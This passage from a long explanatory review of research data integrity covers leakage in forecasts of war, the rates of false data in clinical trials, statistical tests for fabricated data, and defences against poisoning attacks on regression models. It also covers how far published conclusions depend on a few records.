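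1. The test set had more than 95% of its values missing, and 70 of the 90 variables were blank in every row.
2. The researchers filled the blanks with a program that read the training and test rows together. To choose each value, the program also used the outcome column, which recorded war or peace.
3. A filled-in figure for a country's agricultural exports, for instance, therefore depended partly on whether a war had broken out.
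4. The forest had learned from training rows with blanks filled in the same way, so it could work back from such a figure to the outcome.
5. The test score counted these answers as successful forecasts.

The fault favoured the forest over logistic regression because the filled-in export figures for peaceful cases lay in a narrow range, which a tree can isolate by splitting above and below it. Logistic regression has one coefficient per variable, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as exports increase.

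Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with one input, which had a standard deviation of 1 and was on average one unit higher in cases of war. The best possible method classifies about 69% of these cases correctly, or about 51% when 95% of the inputs are missing. But when they filled in the missing values as the 2016 paper had, the random forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

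They then corrected three papers by filling in the training and test data separately, or by filling in the test data using only the training data. The table gives each model's AUC, a ranking score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| | Best flexible model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
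| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Logistic regression does better in two of the corrected comparisons, and the flexible model leads by 0.01 in the other. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that even with the method corrected, a test set missing 95% of its values is not a good one, so the figures of 0.64 and 0.68 are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast wars.

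The papers from 2017 and Wang's from 2019 went wrong because they reused the filled-in file from 2016 instead of the original data. In 777 rows where the original dataset had no outcome, that file listed "peace". Another 2019 paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a separate fault, which was that some of its inputs were proxies for the outcome. After correction, none of its models did better than predicting that each country would stay as it had been the year before.

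Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers with complete code and data. They found errors in exactly the four that claimed an advantage for complex models. All four appeared in leading political science journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the articles alone.

These papers did not estimate causal effects, but a reader could easily draw causal conclusions from them. Agricultural exports were more important than most other variables in the 2016 random forest, though some of that importance probably came from the filled-in values. That importance could be mistaken for evidence that these exports help cause or prevent wars.

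Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, down from 329 papers in an earlier version of their work. They call this count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews did not check code. The count also does not show how common leakage is, because they did not draw a representative sample of papers. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarkers published in November 2025, still describes leakage as a recurring problem and adds that most demonstrations come from methodological research, not prospective biomarker trials.

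### How common false data are

Estimating how often data are false requires examining many studies, not just those involved in scandals. Carlisle (2020), an anaesthetist and an editor of the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, did this in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*. He assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, and for some he obtained a spreadsheet with a row for every patient. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data would have justified retraction.

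| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet available | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No spreadsheet | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

The 44% comes from a selected set of trials, so it is not an estimate for medical trials in general. Until early 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only when he was suspicious, and he found false data in eight of the 16 he received. After that, the journal routinely requested them from the countries that submitted the most papers, including China, Egypt, India, Japan and South Korea. Of the 137 spreadsheets from this period, 59 (43%) contained false data. The rate was therefore similar when trials were no longer selected by suspicion, but they were still selected by country. Rates also differed widely between countries, from two of 11 Japanese spreadsheets to nine of ten Egyptian ones. Carlisle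 wondered whether his own expectations had contributed to these differences, since he made every judgement himself and knew where the trials came from.

"False" covers wrong calculations and copying errors as well as fraud. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what looked like honest mistakes.

The 2% figure for trials without spreadsheets is almost certainly too low, because a paper's summary tables give an editor little to check. Carlisle also missed faults in some spreadsheets at first. In one trial, he noticed repeated runs of numbers only at the fourth revision, and its authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Journals later published 24 of the trials in which he had found false data, so a meta-analysis could include them.

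Newer work on submitted trials supports the point about spreadsheets. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reports that the problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise looked much like the rest. Identifying them often depended on patient-level data, which are frequently unavailable after publication. In a 2025 follow-up, *Ask, and it shall be given you*, the journal's editors requested patient data and statistical code for every trial they sent to peer review over nine months. This avoided selecting trials by suspicion or country, although it left out papers rejected before review. The study examined whether authors would share their files, so it does not replace Carlisle's estimate of how many files contain false data.

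Inventing a whole trial has also become easier. In 2023 the eye specialists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in JAMA Ophthalmology that the language model GPT-4 had produced a dataset of imaginary patients in which one cornea operation gave better results than another. An earlier trial with real patients had found similar results for the two operations. The journal Nature asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the file. They found that many patients had a recorded sex that did not fit their names, some measurements taken before surgery were unrelated to those taken after it, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8.

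Wilkinson and Lu could find these faults because they had the individual rows. Published articles normally give only averages and percentages, not names or individual ages. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a newer model would probably leave fewer such traces.

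## How corrupted records are detected, and what escapes detection

Wilkinson and Lu examined one suspicious file and had access to every row. Since the 2010s, statisticians and security researchers have built more general tests. Some use only the records, or only the averages in a published article. Others measure how the records affect a model, or compare the places the records came from.

### Checks on the records themselves

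The simplest check is to search for repeated rows and impossible values. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) describes how three young researchers noticed many duplicated rows in datasets from Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist. An investigation found that he had fabricated data for 55 of his own publications and ten of his students' doctoral theses. A search for duplicates requires the rows themselves and enough columns that two genuine rows would rarely match, and it misses copies in which even one digit has been changed.

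Digit tests use the Newcomb-Benford law, which gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit a:

share = log₁₀((a + 1)/a)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A checker counts the leading digits in a column and tests whether they depart from these shares. The law suits quantities that range from single digits to many thousands, such as the populations of towns. It doesn't suit systolic blood pressure, where most genuine readings begin with 1, and it can't be used to check a column that records death as 0 or 1. Crone and Green say the test needs at least 250 values.

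Hartgerink and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, asked researchers to invent data for a classic psychology experiment, then tested whether statistical checks could tell the 28 invented datasets from 21 that were presumably genuine. Digit tests did no better than chance. Checking whether the effect was too large, whether the spread of the data was too uniform, and whether variables that normally go together still did worked fairly well to excellently. These three checks work best when there is genuine data on the same topic for comparison, which may not exist for a new question.

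The check on spread has exposed real cases. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn noticed a psychology paper in which the groups had very different means but almost identical standard deviations. When he simulated honest sampling 100,000 times, standard deviations that similar turned up in about 0.015% of the runs.

#### Means that cannot occur

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a published mean is possible, using only the mean and the number of people it was calculated from. Suppose 30 patients rate their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and an article reports a mean of 4.35. The patients' scores must add up to a whole number. A total of 130 gives a mean of 4.33 and a total of 131 gives 4.37, so no set of 30 scores has a mean of 4.35.

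With n patients, a mean can end in only n of the 100 possible pairs of decimals. GRIM therefore detects a mean made up at random with probability 1 − n/100, which is 70% for 30 patients and 20% for 80. With 100 or more patients, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect made-up means.

GRIM had its best-known success with four articles about pizza from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab. *Statistical heartburn*, a critique of the articles, explains that the critics could test almost all of the means because they came from groups of fewer than 100 people. Crone and Green reported at least 150 inconsistent or impossible figures across the four articles. A related program called SPRITE builds datasets that match a reported mean and standard deviation. The datasets it built for another of the lab's studies suggested that some children aged three to five must have eaten at least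 46 carrots.

However, impossible means are a poor sign of fraud in general. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, compared 70 psychology articles that journals had retracted for false data with 366 similar articles. Of the means that GRIM could test, 98.0% passed in the retracted articles and 98.5% in the others. Crone often had to infer the group sizes, which may have blurred the comparison. But similar pass rates would be expected anyway, because anyone who invents a whole dataset and lets software calculate the averages will get possible means.

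Effect sizes separated the two sets of articles better. The median standardised effect was 0.95 in the retracted articles and 0.57 in the others. Even so, a test of each retracted article against its own comparison articles flagged only 19 of the 36 with enough data. The sample may also make the method look more effective than it is, because an implausibly large effect is one reason people investigate an article.

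A failed test does not mean that the overall conclusion is wrong. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a 2026 review of animal experiments, applied GRIM to 11 studies and found possible inconsistencies in seven. Leaving out all seven did not materially change the pooled results.

### Trial arms that are too alike

Articles about randomised trials usually include a table of the patients' characteristics before treatment, such as average age and the share of men in each arm. Randomisation makes the arms similar but not identical, and the size of the remaining differences follows known laws of chance. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* explains that some forgers make the arms too similar so that reviewers will not object, while others make them too different because they do not know what random data look like.

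To test a table, a checker calculates a p-value for the difference between the arms on each characteristic. In an honest trial, these p-values should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that ten unrelated characteristics would all be balanced closely enough to give p-values above 0.8 is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The checker combines the p-values into one figure for the trial and flags trials where that figure is extremely high or low.

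That calculation depends on the characteristics being unrelated. Heavier patients also tend to have larger waists and higher blood pressure, so a trial that balances one of these will probably balance the others. If all ten characteristics were measures of body size, the probability would be closer to one in five. Rounding and skewed data can also distort the p-values. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, a 2026 study that applied the method to a consecutive sample of trials, could not confirm its findings because it had no raw data.

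Researchers also disagree about what a good result means. After testing 167 trials of spine treatments, one group concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) objects that such tests can reveal errors or improbable data, but only an investigation can determine whether fraud caused them. The objection seems right, especially since a forger can randomise real patients properly and then change only the outcomes, leaving the baseline table accurate.

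### Records that fit the model badly

False rows that pull a model away from the truth may lie far from the pattern of the others, and security researchers have often relied on this. Jagielski and colleagues, whose attack on warfarin doses showed how much damage false rows can do, also proposed a defence called TRIM. It takes a training file and the number of rows thought to be genuine, and works in a loop:

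1. Fit a regression to a subset of that size.
2. Calculate every row's residual, the gap between its outcome and the prediction.
3. Keep the rows with the smallest residuals and fit the regression again.
4. Stop when the kept rows no longer fit any better.

In 2018 tests, regressions trained this way had prediction errors within 1% of those trained on clean data. However, the attacks in those tests were designed only to do as much damage as possible, not to make the false rows hard to notice.

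Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack that does try. It chooses false rows to maximise

α × (the model's prediction error) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

after rescaling the two quantities so that neither dominates. With α at 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α at 0.1 mostly about hiding. The risk term is lowest for points about one standard deviation from the line that fits the clean data. Around a third of genuine rows would normally lie at least that far away, so the false ones do not stand out.

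The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the type of model but not the defence. Across four datasets covering loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use, stealthier attacks did less damage per false row. But most defences failed to stop the stealthy attacks, and at α = 0.1 they usually left the model with a larger error than no defence. The defences did even worse when the model was a neural network.

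The defences did harm because they threw away genuine rows. Once false rows make up a large share of the file, the fitted line moves towards them, and some genuine rows end up further from it than the false ones. In one simulated example, this happened when about 24% of the rows were false, even though TRIM was given the exact number to remove. Such shares are far above the 1 or 2% in Kim's audit, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider them realistic for sensor networks, where one security flaw may let an attacker into many devices.

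Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian regression, which gives each row a predicted outcome and a variance:

variance = noise in the data + uncertainty about the coefficients

BayesClean rejects rows that fall outside a band around the prediction, with a width set by the variance. False rows that don't fit the pattern raise the estimated noise and so widen the band, which protects genuine rows from rejection. The analyst doesn't have to guess how many rows are false. BayesClean outperformed most other defences when more than 20 to 30% of the rows were false, including under stealthy attack. With fewer false rows it was only competitive, and it sometimes did worse than no defence on neural networks. The study measured prediction errors, so it is unknown how well BayesClean would protect an estimated treatment effect.

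Trimming would not remove the false records from the hospital network's drug study. If the analyst fitted death rates to the faulty file and removed the ten rows with the largest residuals, all ten would be mildly ill patients who really died, because their fitted risk of death was only 4%. The ten patients falsely recorded as survivors have residuals of only 0.1, so their rows would stay in the file.

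#### Spectral signatures

Security researchers also look for false rows that pull a model in the same direction. For each row they calculate a gradient g, a list of numbers that describes how the row would change the model's coefficients. They then find the direction v along which the gradients vary most and give each row the score

score = ((g − ḡ) · v)²

where ḡ is the average gradient. Rows with the highest scores are suspects. This pattern is called a spectral signature, and the same calculation can use a neural network's internal representation of each row in place of its gradient.

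SEVER, one of the defences that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested, removes rows with high scores of this kind. Like TRIM, it mostly worked when few rows were false, but it got worse as the share of false rows grew, and eventually genuine rows could have larger gradients than false ones. A small group of unusual but genuine patients can also pull the model in one direction, so a high score may only mean that the group is rare.

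### Influence scores and data valuation

A row's influence is how much adding or removing it changes an answer. Kim's audit and audits that remove records both use influence to measure how vulnerable an estimate is. Other researchers use it to look for the rows responsible for a particular error.

In a large neural network, the influence of any one row can be close to zero even when false rows together determine the answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 50 false images in a training set of 50,000. They could remove up to half of the training set at random without correcting the wrong prediction, because the remaining false images were enough to cause it.

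Their remedy was to train many models on random subsets of various sizes, some small, and use a regression to work out which images made the wrong prediction more likely. The best version found 87% of the false images, and about 97% of the images it flagged were false. By their formula, this took roughly 18,700 models, though each started from an already trained network. They also had to start from a prediction they knew to be wrong, which an analyst who believes that the drug works does not have.

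Data valuation scores each row by how much it improves a model's performance on a separate, clean set of data. The analyst discards the rows with the lowest scores and fits the model again. Koyuncu and colleagues tried this against their attacks with missing values, after filling in the blanks. In the house-price data, the hidden association became significant again with KNN-Shapley, but only after 30% of the rows were discarded. The coefficients were still six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. In the wine data, discarding half the rows with another method, LAVA, did not make the association significant again.

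Attackers can also target the scores themselves. Some proposals would pay people according to how much their data contribute to a model, which would give them a reason to cheat. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, manipulated images and text to inflate such payments. One attack, which needed only the model's answers to queries, raised payments by 185% to 643%. It exploited the fact that many scoring methods tend to treat outliers as influential. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, altered influence scores as they wished by making small changes to the model, without touching the data. Neither group tried to hide false records from an audit, but both results give a reason not to treat high scores as proof of good data.

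### Why deleting influential records can create bias

A record may be influential because it is false or because it accurately describes something rare. In the hospital network's accurate file, where the drug has no effect, few severely ill patients take the drug and few mildly ill patients go without it. AIPW gives these patients a weight of five, so a death among them has a large influence on the estimate.

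There are 24 such deaths, 20 among severely ill patients on the drug and four among mildly ill patients without it. Each has an AIPW value of at least 4 in size, while no other patient's exceeds 1.2, so an analyst looking for outliers might delete all 24. Mortality among the severely ill would then be zero with the drug and 20% without it, and among the mildly ill it would be 4% with the drug and zero without it. The estimated effect would go from zero to −7.8 percentage points, so deleting true records would create a larger false benefit than the export fault did.

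On the faulty file, the same search would wrongly flag the ten deaths that remain among the severely ill patients on the drug, and deleting those would roughly double the false effect. The false survivors would have the same influence as the 80 real survivors in their group, because their rows are identical in the simplified file and no calculation on those rows can separate them. Influence scores can still help an analyst choose which records to check against the ward's notes, as long as the analyst does not delete any merely because they are influential.

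### Comparing the places the records came from

A fault in one hospital's software affects only that hospital's records, so an analyst can recalculate the effect with each hospital left out in turn. Suppose the hospital with the fault supplied half the patients in every group, five smaller hospitals supplied a tenth each, and each group's true death rate was the same at all six hospitals.

| Records used | Estimated effect of the drug |
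|---|---|
| All six hospitals | −5.0 points |
| Without any one of the small hospitals | −5.6 points |
| Without the large hospital | 0 |

The result depends entirely on the large hospital, so the analyst would know to check its records. In real data the contrast would be less clear, because small hospitals have noisy death rates and hospitals differ in their patients and care. The method also fails if every hospital uses the same faulty software, or if an attacker spreads false records evenly across all of them.

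Organisers of trials with many centres make similar comparisons while the trial is still running, a practice known as central monitoring. Van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues applied one such procedure to data from a trial with known fraud and describe it as effective (*A computationally simple central monitoring procedure*). That is stronger evidence than a test on invented data, although one case cannot show how often the procedure would miss fraud elsewhere.

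Grouping records by source also helps with influence scores. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues planted false product reviews in two of 300 groups of reviewers. With 1,500 models, the grouped search found about 60% of the false sources with almost no false alarms. With the same number of models, a search that ignored the groups found nothing.

#### A sample that someone has checked

A trusted, independently verified sample provides information that the suspect file lacks. A method called DUTI looks for the training rows that most influence a model's errors on such a sample. In tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, DUTI generally performed well but did poorly on the Boston house price data.

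The hospital network could build a trusted sample by comparing some of its records with the ward's notes. An analyst who picked patients at random from all 1,000 would need to check about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten false records. Picking only from the 100 severely ill patients on the drug would reduce that to 25. But an analyst who checks only surprising results will miss faults that produce the expected answer. The comparison will also miss false records if the ward staff invented the notes to match.

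### Patterns of missing values

When true values are missing, an analyst can compare how often this happens in each hospital, treatment group and type of patient. If ten outcomes are blank among the 100 severely ill patients on the drug and none are blank anywhere else, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Negative controls can also help if the same fault removes records of an event that the drug cannot affect.

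An attacker can hide the difference by removing more data. Suppose they blank the outcomes of ten patients who died in that group, then blank 10% of the outcomes in every other group at random. Every group is now missing 10% of its outcomes, so comparing missing rates doesn't reveal the tampering. Mortality among the severely ill on the drug still falls from 20% to about 11%, while mortality in the other groups stays about the same.

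More sophisticated tests can show that values are not missing completely at random, but they cannot in general show whether the missing values themselves affected what went missing. Koyuncu and colleagues cite a 2008 proof that for every model that includes such an effect, another model without it fits the observed data equally well.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of corrupted datasets and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 50 of 1,000 datasets are corrupted, it catches 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 950 clean datasets, or about 47. Only 49% of its alarms are therefore right. The figure depends heavily on how common corruption is:

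| Share of datasets corrupted | True alarms per 1,000 datasets | False alarms per 1,000 datasets | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 47 | 49% |
| 44% | 396 | 28 | 93% |

The last row uses the share of trials with false data that Carlisle found when he had spreadsheets. That row may fit an editor who tests only suspicious submissions, while a journal that screens everything is probably closer to the first two rows. Hartgerink and colleagues argue against widespread and possibly automatic use of such tests for a different reason, which is that invented data may be irregular in one respect but not another. They add that a test can raise many false alarms, or miss many invented datasets, when its assumptions do not hold.

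A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. With 5% of datasets corrupted, a dataset that fails two independent tests of this quality has about a 94% chance of being corrupted. But two tests on the same file are rarely independent. Accurate records of unusual patients, for example, could trigger both a residual test and an influence test. A comparison with the original records is much more likely to provide new information.

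Passing the test is reassuring only if the 90% detection rate applies to the kind of corruption in question. If it does, and 5% of datasets are corrupted, about one in 180 of those that pass would still be corrupted. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (2026), which flags trials with an abnormal spread of outcomes, defines its detection rate for one targeted type of fraud. The rate may be much lower for other types. Many of these tests are also public, so a careful forger can adjust the data until it passes.

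## How few records a conclusion depends on, and how the damage can be limited

An analyst who cannot tell whether any records are false can still calculate how much a conclusion depends on a few of them. Suppose a survey of 4,000 households finds a significant effect, and removing three households would make it non-significant. The finding could then be due to three faulty records, or to three unusual households that happened to be interviewed. This calculation uses only the records already in the file, whereas Kim's audit measures the effect that added records could have.

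### The largest change from removing a few records

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) defines a measure of how much a conclusion depends on a small share of the records. The analyst picks a quantity of interest, such as the estimated effect or the lower end of its 95% interval, and a share α of the N records, such as 1%. The *maximum influence perturbation* is the largest change in that quantity that removing at most αN records can produce, and the *most influential set* is the set of records whose removal produces that change. The analyst can also look for the smallest share of records whose removal changes the sign of the effect, makes the effect non-significant, or produces a significant effect in the opposite direction.

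Trying every possible set takes too long. A file of 400 records contains more than a billion sets of four, so at one second per analysis the search would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use a derivative instead. Each record gets a weight w, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes, and φ(w) is the quantity of interest computed with those weights. When only a few weights change,

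φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1)·ψᵢ

Here φ(1) is the original answer, and ψᵢ, the influence score of record i, is the rate at which φ changes as that record's weight increases. Removing the record lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so φ falls by about ψᵢ. Removing several records lowers φ by about the sum of their scores. To lower φ as much as possible, the analyst therefore sorts the records by score and removes those with the highest scores.

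For a plain average of N values d, differentiating gives

ψᵢ = (dᵢ − average)/N

Suppose a small study has five matched pairs of patients, with one patient in each pair on a drug. The table shows how much better the treated patient recovered. The average difference is +1, in favour of the drug.

| Pair | Difference | Influence score | Predicted average without the pair | Actual average without the pair |
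|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −1.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| D | −2 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| E | −3 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The scores correctly show that the sign of the result depends on pair A, but they understate the change because one pair is a fifth of this file. When the analyst removes a fraction α of the records, the true change in an average is 1/(1 − α) times the predicted change. That factor is 1.25 here, but only 1.01 when the analyst removes 1% of the records.

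The method works for any estimator that solves smooth equations, including linear and logistic regression, but not for decision trees. After finding a set of records, the analyst should remove it and run the analysis again. If the conclusion changes, the analyst has proved that it is fragile, no matter how rough the approximation was. If it doesn't change, removing some other set might still change it.

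### What the method found in published economics

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known randomised studies. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and researchers later surveyed winners and losers. Mexico's Progresa programme gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages, and researchers measured consumption in those households and among ineligible neighbours. The last row of the table is the Mexican trial of small loans that Carreau and colleagues attacked with 20 deletions and repetitions.

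| Study and outcome | Estimated effect | Removals to lose significance | Removals to change the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid lottery, health good or better | +3.9 points | 163 (0.70%) | 286 (1.22%) |
| Medicaid lottery, days of good mental health | +0.60 days | 42 (0.19%) | 124 (0.57%) |
| Cash transfers, poor households | +33.9 | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
| Cash transfers, ineligible neighbours | +21.5 | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |
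| Small loans, business profit | −4.5 (not significant) | – | 1 (0.01%) |

In the loan trial, removing one of the 16,561 households changed the estimate from −4.5 to +0.4, and removing 15 made it +7.0 and statistically significant. In each of six other trials of small loans, removing less than 1% of the households could change either the sign or the significance of the effect on profit.

The results for poor households in Mexico were much more robust, so not every result the method tests is fragile. For their ineligible neighbours, the original researchers had already dropped households with very high consumption, but the result still depended on three of the remaining households, so trimming extreme values doesn't guarantee a robust conclusion.

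The same weakness exists outside economics. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) examines which genes are more active in diseased gut cells than in healthy ones. Removing less than 1% of the cells could flip the result for thousands of genes, and removing a single cell could flip it for hundreds of them. Biologists usually summarise such results by listing the top ten groups of related genes, and removing 1 to 2% of the cells could replace at least half of that list.

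### Records that hide one another

Adding up separate influence scores can miss records that matter only in combination. Suppose three patients took one unit of a drug and each got 1 point worse, while two patients took three units and each improved by 3 points. The analyst fits a straight line through zero and finds an improvement of 0.71 points per unit. Each high-dose patient has an influence score of 0.12, so subtracting both scores gives a predicted slope of 0.47 without them. Refitting the line without them gives a slope of −1. Removing just one leaves the slope at 0.50 because the other keeps it positive, an effect statisticians call masking.

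Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for this kind of regression:

fall in the slope = (sum of x·r over the removed records) / (sum of x² over the kept records)

where x is the dose and r is the patient's residual from the original line. For the two high-dose patients, the top is 5.14 and the bottom is 3, so the slope falls by 1.71, from 0.71 to −1. The first-order approximation has the same top but divides by the sum of x² over all five patients, which is 21. It ignores the fact that the remaining patients determine the slope much less firmly once the high doses are gone.

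Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested how often such problems make a method overlook a fragile conclusion. They used ordinary linear regression and removed less than 1% of the data. The methods that add up separate effects could fail when a small clump of records lay far from the rest, or when one record had an extreme position but a small residual. More elaborate methods designed for linear regression also failed some tests. Only a simple greedy method passed every test. It removes the most influential record, refits the model and repeats. In the dose example, it removes one high-dose patient and gets a slope of 0.50, then removes the other and gets −1.

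A greedy method can never put a record back, however, and Konrad and Kuschnig use an example with five points to show how this can make it choose the wrong records. The method first removes the point that has the most influence on its own. But the best set of three to remove consists entirely of other points, which have little influence separately and flatten the line completely when removed together.

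Konrad and Kuschnig's own algorithm finds the k records whose removal would change the slope most. It starts with a guess η at the largest possible change, gives each record the score x·r + η·x², and selects the k highest. It then calculates how much removing those records would change the slope, uses that as the next η, and repeats until the selection no longer changes. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this always ends with the best set. Checking every set of ten in a file of 100 records would take about 200 days, even at a millionth of a second per set.

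The algorithm also works with flexible models. An analyst can use a forest or a neural network to predict each patient's treatment and outcome from their characteristics, subtract the predictions, and run the regression on what remains. The guarantee then holds only with those predictions fixed, because the algorithm removes records only from the final regression. Konrad and Kuschnig also prove that, for a fixed number of removals, errors in the predictions matter less as the file grows, provided the prediction models are accurate enough. Their proof does not cover refitting those models without the removed records. Refitting could matter a great deal, as it did in Kim's audit of added records.

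Influential records are harder to find in complicated Bayesian models. Broderick and colleagues tried to reduce an estimate of how much the effect of small loans varies between countries, but the estimate increased when they removed the records their approximation had selected. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) extended the approximation to Bayesian analyses that rely on random simulation. The extended version was accurate for linear regression but had mixed results for models with several layers.

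### SubCure, and why the smallest set is hard to find

Gabbay, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, built SubCure, a program that searches for a small set of records whose removal brings the estimated average treatment effect into a range the analyst chooses. It groups similar records into clusters, samples a few from each to find the most influential cluster, and removes an influential record from that cluster. It then repeats the process, updating the influence scores after every ten removals.

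One test used the Twins data, which Koyuncu and colleagues had attacked by hiding values. Being the heavier twin lowered the estimated risk of death by 1.6 percentage points (−0.016). After SubCure removed 270 of the 23,968 records (1.1%), the estimate shrank to −0.0009. Many of the 270 babies seem to have been extremely premature. Two standard outlier detectors missed the influential records, and running either one before SubCure increased total removals to 714.

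The smallest set has fewer than 270 records. In the same comparison, the program Broderick and colleagues published brought the estimate to −0.0005 by removing 180 records (0.75%). It took 0.06 seconds, while SubCure took about 93. But SubCure can aim for any value, not only zero or the loss of significance. In a survey of software developers, for example, it cut the estimated effect of higher education on salary from $13,236 to $8,269 by removing 67 of 47,702 people.

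SubCure can also look for a whole subgroup to remove. In the Twins data, the effect disappeared when it removed first-born twins who weighed between 1,786 and 1,999 grams. This group makes up 18.3% of the data, far more than the 270 records, but a doctor can more easily judge whether the group is unusual.

Switching to a more sophisticated estimator gave little protection. When Gabbay and colleagues used linear regression to choose which records to remove, the effect estimates from a doubly robust method and from double machine learning shifted too.

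Having many possible sets of records to remove does not by itself make the problem hard. For example, an analyst can lower an average as much as possible by removing the largest values. Gabbay and colleagues prove that their version is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof relies on the classic puzzle of finding numbers in a list that add up to an exact total. Bringing an estimate into a narrow range is difficult for the same reason, because one removal may overshoot and another may have to compensate. This is true even with no confounders to adjust for. Konrad and Kuschnig avoid the difficulty by looking for the largest change that k removals can produce, rather than trying to hit a particular value.

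Adjusting for many variables also makes it harder to find how few records a conclusion depends on, because each removal can change all the coefficients at once. Huang and colleagues describe a method by Moitra and Rohatgi that tries many combinations of coefficients and calculates how many records must be removed for each one. With P variables, the number of calculations grows roughly as P^(P/2), which is 100,000 for 10 variables and about 10 trillion for 20.

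### A true effect can be fragile too

The Twins file comes unusually close to showing the true effect, yet removing 0.75% of its records erased that effect. One objection is that any small effect in noisy data will look fragile by this measure, even if every record is accurate.

In the randomised trial with 10,000 people, 52% recovered with the treatment and 48% without it. Removing about 200 treated people who recovered makes the difference non-significant, and removing 385 brings it to zero. These numbers would be the same whether the treatment works or someone edited the records, so a low number of removals is not evidence of false data.

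Broderick and colleagues agree, and their own theory shows why. By their approximation, a conclusion is fragile when

Δ/σ ≤ shape

where Δ is how far the estimate must move to change the conclusion, and σ is the noise, equal to the standard error multiplied by √N. The shape depends mainly on the share of records removed. For 1%, it is about 0.027 if the influence scores follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.0995. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the records are accurate or the model is correct.

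They reply that fragility matters even when the data are sound. A policy will apply to people who differ somewhat from the sample, for instance because some households refused to answer or conditions have changed since the study. If a handful of households determines the result, the policy may work differently elsewhere. They recommend applying fragile results to other populations more carefully, not discarding them. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to extend a loan programme, but if the worry is false records, the number of records a result depends on is useful mainly as a guide to how accurate the file has to be.

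It also provides information that a standard error does not, because the standard error shrinks as the file grows but the change from removing a fixed share of the records does not. With the same recovery rates, removing just under 4% of the people in the trial would erase the effect whether it had 1,000 people or 100,000. If influence scores are normally distributed, removing the worst 1% of records can move an estimate by more than half the width of its 95% interval once the file has more than about 5,400 records.

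*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) introduces a formal test of whether the most influential records have more influence than chance would explain. Even in good data, the most influential set will look extreme because the analyst searched for it, so the usual cut-offs for a randomly chosen record are too strict. The test uses extreme value theory instead, and applies only to linear regression. When a set fails the test and the conclusion depends on it, the paper recommends publishing the results with and without those records.

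Removal counts can understate the risk from corrupted data, because altering a record can do more damage than removing it. In the trial, removing 100 treated people who recovered cuts the effect from 4 points to about 3, but changing the same 100 records to failures cuts it to 2. An estimate may therefore hold up when 1% of its records are removed but not when 1% are wrong.

The most influential set does not necessarily contain the false records. In the hospital network's faulty file, removing 32 records is enough to eliminate the drug's false benefit of five percentage points. These records are all four deaths among mildly ill patients who did not take the drug and 28 of the deaths among severely ill patients who did not take it. All 32 are true, so removing them leaves the ten false records in the file.

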